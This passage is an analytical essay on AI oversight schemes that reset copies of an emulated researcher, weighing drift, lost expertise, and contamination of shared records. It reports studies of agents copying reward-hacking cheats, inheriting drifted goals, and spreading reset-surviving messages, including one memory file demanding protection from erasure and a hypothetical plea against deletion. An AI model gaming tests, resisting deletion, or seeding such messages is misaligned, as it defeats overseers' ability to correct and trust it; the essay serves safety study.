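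The simulated researcher doesn't have to finish in a day. She can send back an expression that calls for another interval, with her notes as the new question. The researcher in that interval wakes on the same morning with no memory of the earlier work and reads the notes. She might instead call for fifty chains of intervals with different starting hints, followed by one more to compare their results. This combines a series of resets with a tree, and the researcher decides its shape as she goes.

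One version of the proposal uses a one-gigabyte file, which can hold about 170 million words. At 250 words a minute, the imitated person could read about 120,000 of them in eight hours, less than a tenth of one percent. She would therefore depend on indexes, summaries and search programs that earlier versions of her had left in the file.

Critics worried about rare accidents in very long chains. A truck might hit the researcher during a simulated day, or she might spill coffee on the keyboard and send back nonsense. Someone in the simulated world might build a hostile AI that takes over the reply. If the chance of such a failure is one in a million per day, a chain of a million days has a 63% chance of at least one. A defender suggested running a thousand slightly different versions of each day and discarding garbled replies, but conceded that this probably wouldn't stop the hostile AI. Another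 critic objected that nobody knows how to build a system that would reliably pursue the goal the researcher finally writes down.

### Sound copies in a faulty tree

With simple resets, an operator mainly has to establish that one mind stays trustworthy for one episode. But a tree of copies can go wrong even when every copy stays trustworthy. Zhu gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of copies proposes getting more views. Another group, which doesn't know the purpose, raises the view count by counting every view three times. Each group has done what it was asked, but revenue hasn't increased.

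The constitution could be damaged in the same way. One copy of the scholar, asked to shorten the chapter on emergencies, might cut a sentence that looks redundant but contains the rule against repeated decrees. Ought also worries about this kind of failure, where nobody makes a visible mistake and nobody sees the whole. It proposes a command that turns the entire tree of questions and answers into a document that copies can inspect. But the copies would have to divide the work of checking a huge tree among themselves, and Ought suspects that they may only be able to do this well once they can already solve hard problems together.

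More copies also make more ordinary mistakes. If each of the seventeen scholars has an independent 1% chance of making a serious error, there is a 16% chance that at least one does. In the ten-level tree with its billion copies, about 11 million would. The effect of these errors depends on whether the copies above notice them, and there is no one above the top copy to correct its errors before the answer goes out.

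Christiano's programme includes two ways to make a group of copies more reliable than any single copy. The first, reliability amplification, combines several attempts at the same question. If each copy is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of eleven is right almost 99% of the time, but only if their errors are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one snapshot. The second, security amplification, is meant to reduce the number of inputs that can make the whole group behave wildly, such as an oddly compelling argument that passes from copy to copy.

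Instructions can also become distorted as they pass down through many levels. Zhu accepts that a well-meaning assistant a hundred levels down could have a badly warped idea of what the operator wants. Christiano proposes using assistants that doubt their own understanding and ask whenever they are unsure. The legal scholar would then have to be cautious as well as fair. Christiano expects a more guarded person to produce a system that is less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests, and leaves open whether a prudent person could produce one that is both capable and faithful to those interests.

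## The case that short lives waste expertise and break up long projects

The legal scholar's copies can draft a clause in an hour only because she spent decades learning law before the scan. Anything a copy has to learn after the scan must fit into one episode or be passed to the next copy in writing. In 2018 several critics argued that this would cripple any large project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, set out the objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano answered inside the essay, and the argument continued in the comments. "Capability amplification" is Christiano's name for making a group of copies more able than any one of them.

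### A day to learn algebra

Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine an agent that knows only simple arithmetic but is bright enough to understand algebra by the end of a day. Each copy of the agent runs for one day in total before the operator ends it. Yudkowsky asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on how quickly the slope of the error changes. He chose this method because no everyday comparison explains it well enough to build anything with. Acceleration gives people a feel for second derivatives, but someone who doesn't understand calculus is very unlikely to think of a comparison that does the same for the whole method.

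The copies could still finish a long project by rote. A person with pencil and paper can carry out a computer program by following rules about which symbol to write next, without knowing what the program does. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone in a room who answers questions in Chinese this way without understanding the language. Yudkowsky adds that this person could not use the room to order the food they like.

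The scholar's fairness would be just as useless if ten thousand of her copies each shuffled symbols in a calculation that none of them understood, because it could not affect the result. The objection is therefore as much about safety as about waste, since the operator chose the scholar for her judgement and she can only judge what she has had time to understand.

Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole. He argued that a system goes wrong because something in it pushes it that way, such as a powerful search for whatever scores well. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such push and combine them without adding one. On ability, he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each had little time, and he proposed to settle the question by experiment.

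Yudkowsky was much less hopeful, partly because he understood that the first copies might be less able than an average person. He doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel. But he thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, so his complaint was more about the copies' short lives and limited ability than about copying itself.

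In the comments, Christiano said he thought people had a good chance of learning to break such tasks into tiny pieces without working by rote, and he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a commenter asked where the demonstrations were. Christiano replied that there was reasonable progress on some easier physics questions, though it was much slower than he had hoped.

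### A week or ten minutes

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay considered the more practical problem of how to upload a human and run the upload at 10,000 times normal speed. The commenter thought solving it would take a competent scientist at least a year of reasoning, and that the scientist would have to keep building new ideas on earlier ones.

Christiano asked whether the commenter really believed that 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each in turn, could not match one scientist who thought for a year. The commenter replied that large teams of one-week scientists could plausibly match any human intellectual progress, and do it safely, but doubted that ten minutes each would be enough. In the commenter's view, ten million ten-minute scientists could not replace even one scientist with a week, unless they worked by rote like transistors in a chip.

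Ten million ten-minute episodes total about 1.7 million hours, or some 40,000 working weeks. So on the commenter's view, 40,000 times as much labour would not make up for the shorter episodes. If that is right, an operator gains nothing by adding copies when episodes are shorter than some minimum length.

The commenter's argument rested on how long a new scientist needs to catch up on earlier work. Human scientists have thinking lives of about 30 years. If that shrank to a week, a new scientist might still absorb decades or centuries of distilled results in a day or two and have most of the week left. In 30 minutes, nobody could learn enough to add to those results. The commenter admitted they hadn't thought carefully about the exact threshold, and neither side had measurements.

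Christiano argued for short episodes on the grounds that research already consists of separable jobs. Different people can do most of the work of considering several approaches, looking for the constraints on each, building models, and checking each model against many observations. He could imagine exceptions among problems that need unusual creativity or complicated concepts that a person has to handle by intuition, but he did not see why uploading would be one of them.

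### Skills that nobody can write down

Some expertise may never make it into the record. In *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, a soldier knows Caesar's histories almost by heart but is nowhere near as good a general as Caesar, who could look at a battlefield and see which lines were about to break. The soldier thinks he might have picked up a little of this skill from years at Caesar's side, but Caesar could not have just told him how to do it.

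After three months of meetings with the same ministers, a copy of the scholar could develop a similar skill and be able to tell when an objection is only for show. She could leave a note that the interior minister often bluffs, but the next copy still wouldn't know when he is bluffing.

The researcher Wei Dai gave a more technical account of the problem, which Christiano reports and accepts. A person who has learned a task may carry the method only in the connections of their brain, where it works only on the kind of input they learned from. An expert translator, for example, can use everything she knows when she sees a whole paragraph. But in one version of Christiano's scheme, each copy receives fewer than 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, which leaves less room for manipulative material but also too little text for a translator to do much with. Her copies could still produce a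 translation by carrying out the steps of a translation program, but they would do so without using her knowledge of either language.

An emulation that reads full pages loses less expertise in a reset. Every instance starts with all the skills the scholar had on the day of the scan, so a reset removes only what the instance has learned since.

Christiano conceded that a group of copies can recover such a skill only by learning it again from scratch, but he didn't think they needed to recover it. In his view, the group needs a good way of turning data into decisions, and the operator can supply the data again. He thought the test was whether people who never trained at the task could do it by dividing up the work. This seems a good answer for the country's case law, which is all in print. It is weaker for the ministers, because even if the operator had filmed every meeting, a new copy would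 need months to watch the films.

Christiano also claimed that people can pass on anything they can formalise, or state as explicit rules and definitions. On this view, intuition only reaches the same conclusions faster. So calculus is no obstacle, because a large group can replace one mathematician's quick insight with a very long series of small steps. The group can even divide a single idea. If a theory describes the world as the only thing that satisfies conditions A and B, one person can keep track of A and another of B, and they can send each other questions.

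One copy might handle the constitutional rule that courts can strike down a decree, and another the rule that parliament can overrule the courts. Together they can work out whether a particular decree survives. But a scholar who knew both rules might notice, without being asked, that a president with a friendly parliament could ignore the courts completely, while the two copies will find this only if someone asks. Christiano invited his critics to name something that one person can do with an idea and a group sharing it cannot, and noticing unasked questions is a plausible example.

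He separately proposed handling flashes of insight by having the group generate an enormous number of ideas and having other copies pick out the good ones. He acknowledged that a search this powerful may turn up a proposal that fools the judges. He therefore wanted far more effort to go into judging than into searching, and hoped that copies could divide the judging among themselves even where they could not divide the inventing. Rote work has a similar danger, because copies who only follow formal steps may have trouble telling whether a hypothesis merely predicts well or is a program with aims of its own.

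### Work whose parts depend on one another

Another commenter asked how much a worker must know about the whole job to take the next step. For some jobs, the worker needs to know very little. In the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, one table of numbers holds everything needed for the next step, so a new worker can pick up the table, do one step and pass it on.

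Other searches need what the commenter called "wide" state, meaning that the searcher has to remember where they are, where they have been, and what they thought of the places they didn't explore. For example, a group of short-lived workers could analyse a chess position by each following a different line of play. This works well until one of them discovers a trap that changes the value of all the other lines. A single player would remember the trap and look for it everywhere, but the other workers won't know about it unless someone tells them.

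The commenter suspected that the most important problems in science and engineering are like this. A scientist might spend the whole week learning earlier scientists' work, and then the operator would replace that scientist with another who spent the next week the same way.

Christiano answered that many copies could hold the wide state between them, though he called it an open question whether this works. A branch that needs another branch's findings can rerun that branch as part of its own work. He didn't mind the repetition, because his training method never runs the full tree and only trains a model to approximate its answers. But an operator who actually employs copies has to pay for the repeated work. If the constitution has ten chapters and the team on each one reruns the work on the other nine, the operator pays for a hundred chapters' worth of work.

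A later critic of HCH thought the main problem for large groups is credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a result good or bad. Suppose a rehearsal in a mock parliament exposes a gap in the emergency chapter. The fault might lie with the copy that chose the sub-questions, a copy that answered one badly, or the copy that left half an answer out of its summary. Nobody can ask these copies what happened, because they all ended long before the rehearsal.

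Another participant, who also doubted HCH for other reasons, replied that real organisations find this hard because their members try to claim credit, and that copies with the same aims would have no reason to. The critic had worked in firms of about twenty people who mostly shared the same aims and still had trouble coordinating. The critic also expected copies to play down evidence against their own answers out of habit, which would tend to help those answers travel further up the tree.

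A third person supported the critic with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates often spent hours a week negotiating which outings were allowed. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Before the change, they had no easy way to find out how much each person's plans would burden the others. Dishonesty had not been the problem, because they trusted one another to report honestly both before and after.

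The story is about a single house, and its ending partly supports HCH, since copies could use prices too. One defender suggested that up to 99% of a tree's labour could go into organising, checking and training, a share no human firm could afford. The critic answered that this work is about as hard as the problem the copies were supposed to solve.

### How reading crowds out work

*Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* also contains a calculation that applies to resets. It assumes a subject in which nobody can discover anything new until they have learned everything already known, and in which students learn discoveries ten times as fast as their masters made them. The first master works for 70 years and writes a book. The second reads it in seven years and does 63 years of research, bringing the total to 133 years of research. The third brings it to about 190 (the story gives 200, but its subtraction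 is wrong). The total approaches 700 years but never reaches it. By the fiftieth generation, a master finishes studying with less than five months to live.

The same thing happens if subjective hours replace the 70-year lives. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose each new instance must read the whole record, at 15,000 words an hour, and each hour of useful work adds 100 words to it. After U useful hours, the record contains 100 × U words and takes U/150 hours to read. That reading is the start-up cost. In an episode of T hours, the instance has this much time left for new work:

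T − U/150

This falls to zero when U = 150 × T. With one-hour episodes, the project can never accumulate more than 150 hours of useful work, less than a month for one ordinary employee. With forty-hour episodes, the limit is 6,000 hours, or three working years. Adding more episodes would not raise this limit, because each new instance would spend its whole episode reading.

Progress slows well before the limit. With one-hour episodes, the first 104 episodes yield 75 hours of useful work, which is tolerable. The next 241 episodes add 60 hours, and the 344 after that add only 13 or 14 hours.

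A reading speed of 15,000 words an hour is also optimistic for difficult material. If the scholar reads legal argument at 3,000 words an hour, the limit for one-hour episodes drops to 30 hours.

An operator can raise the limit by reducing the share of the record that each instance has to read:

limit = 150 × T ÷ share of the record read

If a good summary is a tenth as long as the full record, the limit rises tenfold. Dividing the constitution into ten chapters has the same effect, provided someone working on one chapter can ignore the others. If they also have to read a tenth of every other chapter, they read 19% of the record instead of 10%, and nearly half the gain disappears.

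| What each instance reads | Limit with one-hour episodes | Limit with forty-hour episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 150 hours | 6,000 hours |
| A summary one-tenth as long | 1,500 hours | 60,000 hours |
| One of ten separate chapters | 1,500 hours | 60,000 hours |
| One chapter and a tenth of each of the others | about 790 hours | about 31,600 hours |
| A one-tenth summary of one separate chapter | 15,000 hours | 600,000 hours |

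These limits leave out the time it takes to write the summaries. They would disappear if the summary stayed the same length however much work it covered. A 5,000-word briefing takes twenty minutes to read, which would leave forty minutes for work in every one-hour episode, no matter how long the project lasted. The record can keep growing as long as each instance needs to read only the briefing and perhaps a few pages it looks up.

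Such a briefing is hard to write. In Alexander's story, editors rewrite the masters' books so that students learn twice as fast, which raises the limit from 700 years to 1,400. But editors can only improve what they understand, so they must do the same reading as everyone else. An editor who works for one hour can read at most 15,000 words, which would leave no time to write. For a longer record, several editors would each have to summarise a part, and another would have to combine their summaries. If chapter two and chapter nine contradict each other in a detail that both summaries omit, nobody will see the contradiction.

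Dividing the work by topic gets harder as the number of topics grows. One reader of the story pointed out that someone has to carry useful findings from each branch of a subject to the others. Ten topics make 45 pairs that might need a go-between, and a hundred make 4,950. The reader also said that most real subjects seem to divide much better than the story's alchemy, but wondered whether people never get far in the subjects that don't.

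At the rate assumed above, a century of work at 2,000 hours a year produces 20 million words. A one-week scientist who spent a day and a half catching up, or twelve hours, could read 180,000 words, so the summary would have to be about 110 times shorter than the record. That much compression is conceivable, since a physics textbook condenses far more than a century of research. But textbook authors can spend years on a book and know which results turned out to matter.

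For a learned imitator built on a language model, reading takes much less time but uses up the context window. At 100 words per useful hour, a 750,000-word window would be full after 7,500 useful hours, leaving no room for the work itself. The operator then faces the same choice of what to leave out.

The handovers that take up start-up time also make the work easier to inspect. People who have to explain their work to a stranger every hour leave a record that an overseer can read, whereas a scientist who works alone for years may keep most of the reasoning in their head. An operator who mainly wants to be able to inspect the work might accept spending a third of each episode on reading.

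### Saving a copy that has finished learning

An operator can save much of the time new instances spend learning a subject by following Shulman's procedure of saving a new snapshot from an instance that has already studied it. The new snapshot also keeps skills that nobody can write down, such as recognizing when a minister is bluffing, so it addresses Wei Dai's objection better than any summary could. It also helps with Yudkowsky's objection, because a copy that understands the work can judge whether the work is being put to good use.

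A snapshot saved after the scholar's copy has studied contains its drift as well as its expertise. Suppose the copy studies for 2,000 hours, a working year, and the operator then saves a new snapshot and uses it to run a 100,000-hour job in one-hour episodes. If drift is a steady trend, each worker starts 2,000 steps from the original scholar, so the resets reduce total drift 50-fold, compared with 100,000-fold for workers who start from the original snapshot. If drift is a random walk, each worker starts about 45 steps away, and the reduction is sevenfold instead of 316-fold. Combining the workers' output won't cancel those 45 steps, because every worker starts with the same error.

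To meet the same standard as the original, the new snapshot therefore needs about three million test episodes of its own. A project with separate snapshots for twenty specialities needs about sixty million. As a shortcut, the operator can give the same dilemma to copies of the original and new snapshots and look closely wherever they disagree.

Some disagreement between the trained and untrained copies is an intended result of the training. Suppose the untrained copy wants to let the president extend an emergency decree once, and the trained copy refuses. The trained copy may have read about three presidents who abused this power. It may also have spent a year reading one school of lawyers who distrust all presidents. Both copies would give sincere legal reasons, and the operator may not know enough law to tell whether the trained copy disagrees because it learned more or because its values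 changed. One way to check is to give the untrained copy the three cases and see whether it changes its mind, but that works only if it can follow the argument within its episode.

How the operator chooses the trained copy also matters. Shulman describes training thousands or even millions of copies by different methods, testing their performance, using the best to build the next generation and deleting the rest. This should produce very able workers. But if the operator ranks them only on performance, any change in values that raises the score will spread to the next generation. A copy that has learned to tell examiners what they want to hear might score highest. Shulman suggests using the same methods to strengthen the motives the operator wants, which would at least make those motives a criterion for selection. The operator would still have to measure them, which is harder than marking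 legal drafts.

It is safer to train the copy as briefly as possible and on a narrow subject. Two hundred hours on emergency powers will probably change the scholar less than a full year of constitutional history and dinners with ministers. Each new speciality should also start from the original snapshot. If the operator trains the emergency-powers expert into a tax expert, and the tax expert into a courts expert, the courts expert ends up with the drift from all three courses.

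### The episode lengths that can work

An episode has to last longer than its start-up time and end before the copy drifts further than the operator will tolerate. That upper limit can only be estimated.

Drafting a single chapter leaves a comfortable range of episode lengths. Suppose each copy of the scholar needs twenty minutes to read a 5,000-word briefing that tells it everything it needs to know, and the operator's tests suggest that her outlook stays acceptable for at least forty hours. Useful work then takes up 67% of a one-hour episode, 96% of an eight-hour episode and 99% of a forty-hour episode. The operator should choose about eight hours, because extending to forty would gain only three percentage points and use up the whole safety margin.

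A project can grow until no lifespan is workable. If each copy has to read the full record and the operator still tolerates only forty hours of drift, this happens when the record reaches 600,000 words, after 6,000 hours of useful work. An operator who anticipates this can shorten the record or divide the project before then.

Suppose the operator wants a copy of the scholar to lead the negotiations with the ministers, and she needs 500 hours with them before she can read them well. If the operator tolerates only forty hours of drift, no episode can be long enough for her to learn the skill and still stay within the limit. A summary can't replace the 500 hours because the skill can't be put into words, and the operator can't divide the job among several copies because one negotiator has to follow the whole conversation. If the operator saved a new snapshot after the 500 hours, every later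 copy would start far beyond the forty-hour limit. The operator could use that snapshot only if new tests showed that the scholar's values had survived the 500 hours, which would mean the forty-hour limit had been too strict. Otherwise, someone else would have to negotiate.

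## The case that drift returns through what instances leave behind

A reset restores the snapshot but leaves the record in place. Each new copy of the scholar finds more articles, more notes about the ministers and perhaps a list of working rules that no human wrote. What it reads affects how it behaves, so change can build up in the record even though no copy works for more than an hour.

Resets lose most of their protection if even a little drift passes through the notes that copies leave behind. In the job of 100,000 one-hour episodes, hourly resets reduce steady drift in one direction 100,000-fold only if none of it passes through the notes. If each copy leaves 1% of its one step of drift there, later copies start that much further along. The last copy then begins about 1,000 steps out, and the reduction is only 100-fold. If drift is a random walk, the same 1% carryover lowers the reduction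 from 316-fold to about 95-fold.

### A plan in the library

In 2011, one of Armstrong's readers put this objection to him in symbolic notation. An upload is useful only if it changes the world, and the next instance then wakes in the changed world. That instance may therefore be more or less willing to be reset than the one the operator tested, even though both started from the same state. Earlier instances can store information anywhere in the world they have worked on.

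This weakens the reply to the worry about a resentful instance's escape plan, because a new instance is sure to have the volunteer's original willingness only until it opens the library. Suppose one instance in 10,000 becomes unhappy enough to write a plea against deletion, or about ten over 100,000 episodes. Each reset removes the writer within the hour, but a plea written at episode 10,000 has 90,000 later readers. If it persuades one in a thousand of them, it persuades 90 instances, about nine times the number that became unhappy on their own.

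Armstrong's rule that only a virtual library may pass between instances doesn't block every way drift can return. A copy of the scholar could put a clause protecting software minds from deletion into the draft constitution, or promise a minister a favour in return for such a clause. Operators can also overlook a channel. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating with one another.

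### Patterns that repair themselves

The record can go wrong even if no instance is scheming. A critic of HCH, picturing copies that each think for two weeks, described the danger as attractors, which are sets of messages such that a person who receives one tends to send another from the same set. Someone who reads a very sad text, for example, may write a sad reply. Attractors can also be good, since careful reasoning may prompt more careful reasoning. People are not perfectly predictable, so a pattern may end at any handover. If it has a 99% chance of continuing at each one, it lasts for a hundred handovers on average, or about four days of hourly episodes run around the clock.

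The critic thought that the patterns that last would be the ones that repair themselves. A sequence of flashing lights that made every viewer pass it on would be a poor attractor, because one small copying error would break it. But a garbled version of a familiar attitude works about as well as the original, because the reader's own temperament fills in what is missing. Attractors should therefore look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. For example, if the scholar has a taste for tight definitions and each copy tightens the ones it inherits, the chapter on emergencies could end up covering only cases that never arise.

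A defender of imitation answered that if a faithful imitation of human researchers would end up in some strange pattern of thought, so would the researchers themselves. The critic partly agreed but thought HCH was more vulnerable, because its copies all share one temperament, so none counteracts the others' tendencies, and because the short texts they pass on hold far less than a person remembers from one day to the next. The defender suggested imitating several people together and letting each run last longer, which reduces both problems but gives up some of the protection of short runs.

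The critic also doubted that copies could escape drift by looking for arguments that might change their minds. A copy that asks for such arguments gets the ones that spread most easily among copies, and those may not be sound.

### Where a chain of identical readers ends up

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives a mathematical version of this idea, originally about how languages change. It studies chains in which each learner forms a belief from the previous learner's messages and then produces messages for the next. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each belief before reading anything, and updates it on the messages to get a posterior. The learner then picks a belief at random in proportion to its posterior. If all the learners share a prior, the chance that a learner holds a given belief approaches that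 belief's prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever the first message was.

Copies of one snapshot share a prior, so the theorem suits them well. Say the ministers want either parliament (A) or the president (B) to control the budget. Before reading anything, the scholar's copy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Each copy leaves a note that reflects its own belief nine times in ten and gives the opposite impression otherwise. A copy that reads a note favouring A holds A with probability:

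0.9 × 0.8 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973

After a note favouring B, the probability of A is:

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.308

A predecessor that held A usually leaves a note for A, so its successor holds A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906. After a predecessor that held B, the figure is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374. Each further handover removes nearly half of the remaining distance from 0.8:

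| Handovers | Chance of holding A if the first copy held A | Chance of holding A if the first copy held B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.573 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

The chain settles at 0.8 because another handover leaves that figure unchanged (0.8 × 0.906 + 0.2 × 0.374 = 0.8). The prior affects the chain again with every reader, whereas the first message affects it only once.

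This partly favours resets, because a record that passes through identical readers may drift back towards the snapshot's own biases instead of moving ever further from them. But if the ministers really did want the president to control the budget, ten handovers have erased nearly all trace of that, and the tenth copy believes what the scholar would have guessed without notes. Those biases also differ from her considered values. In Griffiths and Kalish's account, the prior includes everything that makes a belief easy to adopt, such as limits on working memory.

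The comforting part also depends on how the copies choose. If each copy always adopts the more probable belief, it follows the note, since A has a probability of 0.973 after a note for A and 0.308 after a note for B. The chain then switches beliefs one time in ten and settles at 50% for each, so the prior has no influence. If notes are only 75% reliable, A remains more probable (0.57) even after a note for B, so every later copy adopts A. Griffiths and Kalish call a state that the chain can enter but not leave a sink. A chain with several sinks gets stuck in one of them, and the starting point affects which one.

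### Telephone games

Psychologists have studied such chains since the 1930s with versions of the game of telephone, where each player passes on what the last one said. In one experiment, each participant learned how one quantity depends on another from the previous participant's answers. As the theory predicts, the chains moved towards relationships that people find natural. In other experiments, people passed on made-up languages, and the final languages also reflected the structure of the things they had to describe. That is encouraging for an operator whose copies can check their notes against the ministers' letters or the country's case law.

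Language models drift in telephone games too, though not always steadily. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a story that changed in bursts, with quiet stretches between them, as it passed through 50 agents. The word "magic" survived through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after a few handovers. An operator who inspected a record like this during a quiet stretch could easily conclude that the story had stopped changing.

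Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran a much larger test. They gave six models 20 human-written texts and one of three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each combination ran five times for 50 handovers, which makes 1,800 chains. At every step the researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

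final value = I + s × starting value

Repeating the process leads to a resting value of I ÷ (1 − s), and 1 − s measures how strongly the chain pulls towards it. With s = 0.2, for example, a text that starts ten points from the resting value is two points away after 50 handovers.

The pull was strongest when the models continued the text and weakest when they only rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, close to zero, which suggests that a chain can also remove something bad. The direction of other changes depended on the model, with GPT-3.5 tending to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them. A single handover did not reliably predict the later ones. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but by the ninth Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. An operator who tests only how one instance treats one set of notes could therefore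 misjudge how the notes will change over many handovers.

These models are old, and they only had to pass on a text. A copy of the scholar has to fulfil a commission, so a better comparison is an agent that takes over someone else's unfinished work.

### Inherited goals

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated investment fund from *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). An agent receives the goal of maximising profit in its system prompt, the standing instructions that open a session. Stakeholders then send messages urging it to favour companies with low emissions instead. The drift score is 0 if all the money is in investments that serve the assigned goal and 1 if none of it is.

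Over 30 steps, every newer model scored about zero for drift. The researchers then gave the same models a transcript in which an older one, GPT-4o-mini, had drifted for 30 steps, and had them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting, even though the profit instruction was in the system prompt throughout. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

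Another version of the test shows how drift can persist in the state of the world. The system prompt told the agent to reduce emissions for a while and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first 42 steps before a newer model took over. Most newer models recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money to pursue it, but they kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. Similarly, a copy of the scholar might draft every new article well but leave an earlier copy's bad article uncorrected.

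The effect varied with the task. When agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The trading results come from ten runs per experiment and the hospital results from five, so the ranking of models is uncertain. The test also gives the new model a full transcript, as if it had taken every earlier step itself. An operator who resets an imitation would normally pass on only notes and finished work.

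### Cheating that outlasts the cheater

The closest test of the argument keeps the model and its instructions fixed and changes only what it reads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer. A correct program would fail that test. The agents' instructions forbade them to tailor the code to the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. Some agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the figures below come from several of them:

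| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the tests had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

A fresh start from the same weights did not protect these agents, because one bad entry in the record changed what most of them did. It mattered little whose work the entry was, since 84 of 84 agents copied the cheat when it came from a teammate and 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Honest failures also led some agents to cheat. The rate was 14% when the record showed six teammates whose correct code had failed the test, and zero when the record was empty.

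How far the habit carries over to new work depends on what the operator hands on. When the record for a first problem showed an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The figure was 32% when the first record was also empty. When Vaid instead gave the second problem to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a gap small enough to be chance with 168 agents in each group. This is the best evidence here for resets, because ending the conversation and passing on only notes removed most of the carry-over. Showing a new agent the cheat itself brought the carry-over back.

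A single cheat can also spread widely. Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and nobody marked any code as accepted. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so spread depends heavily on the task.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether cheats persist after the models that first wrote them are gone. They trained small models until they learned to fool the test software, then gave some of the resulting code to an ordinary model as reference material. They gave that model's passing solutions to a fresh copy, and repeated the process with further copies. Across the full set of tasks, correct solutions gradually replaced the cheats. But on hard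 tasks the cheats often persisted, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind became more common.

The researchers derived a simple condition for when a rare cheat spreads:

R = k × θ ÷ u

Here k is the number of earlier solutions each agent reads, θ is the chance that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the chance that it solves the task honestly if none is. The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If an agent reads five solutions and θ is 4%, R is 0.25 on an easy task with u at 80%. On a hard task with u at 10%, R is 2, and cheats grow from 1% of the solutions to about 8% in three handovers. Operators most want a long relay of imitations for hard problems, which is where R is most likely to be above 1.

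The cheats also changed between handovers. In the Gemini chain, comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive. Hu and colleagues showed code from the sixth handover to other models that had just failed a test. When shown ten examples, Llama 3.3 70B included a cheat in 38% of its attempts to recover, compared with none when shown the original cheater's code. For Qwen3-235B, the rate rose from 16% to 79%. Each agent worked on only one link of the chain, so this change built up entirely in the record they passed on.

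Susceptibility differs a great deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most susceptible models in Hu and colleagues' experiments. An operator can therefore test a snapshot for this weakness before choosing it, by giving contaminated notes to copies of it. However, none of these models was imitating a particular person, and a faulty programming test is only one kind of temptation. An imitation of a fair-minded scholar might copy less from the notes, or might trust them more if they were written in her style.

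### Messages built to survive a reset

A recent experiment roughly parallels the 2011 worry about a plan in the library. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. Their agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. One file served as a memory, and the software inserted a second file into the agent's instructions whenever the agent restarted. The researchers had a language model rewrite the starting messages over many generations and kept the versions that spread best.

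Some messages survived ten handovers, but many changed, usually towards something the agents found easier to accept. A message about the dominance of American technology became a remark about depending on Linux computers. A manifesto for the supremacy of AI merged with the default instructions to be helpful. These messages kept spreading after losing their original point. The messages that lasted best included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word, and they resemble a sink in Griffiths and Kalish's sense.

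In a related experiment with a team of coding agents, one agent sent the others messages about the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.4's final memory file then contained a proposed right to "protection against arbitrary memory erasure". This is close to the plea that Armstrong's reader feared, though the proposal followed from a message the researchers had optimized to spread.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, idle agents were more susceptible than busy ones, and a short warning in the instructions made agents almost immune. The experiments also suggest that the operator should keep opening instructions where no instance can write to them, because an instance that can edit its successors' instructions can change the starting point itself.

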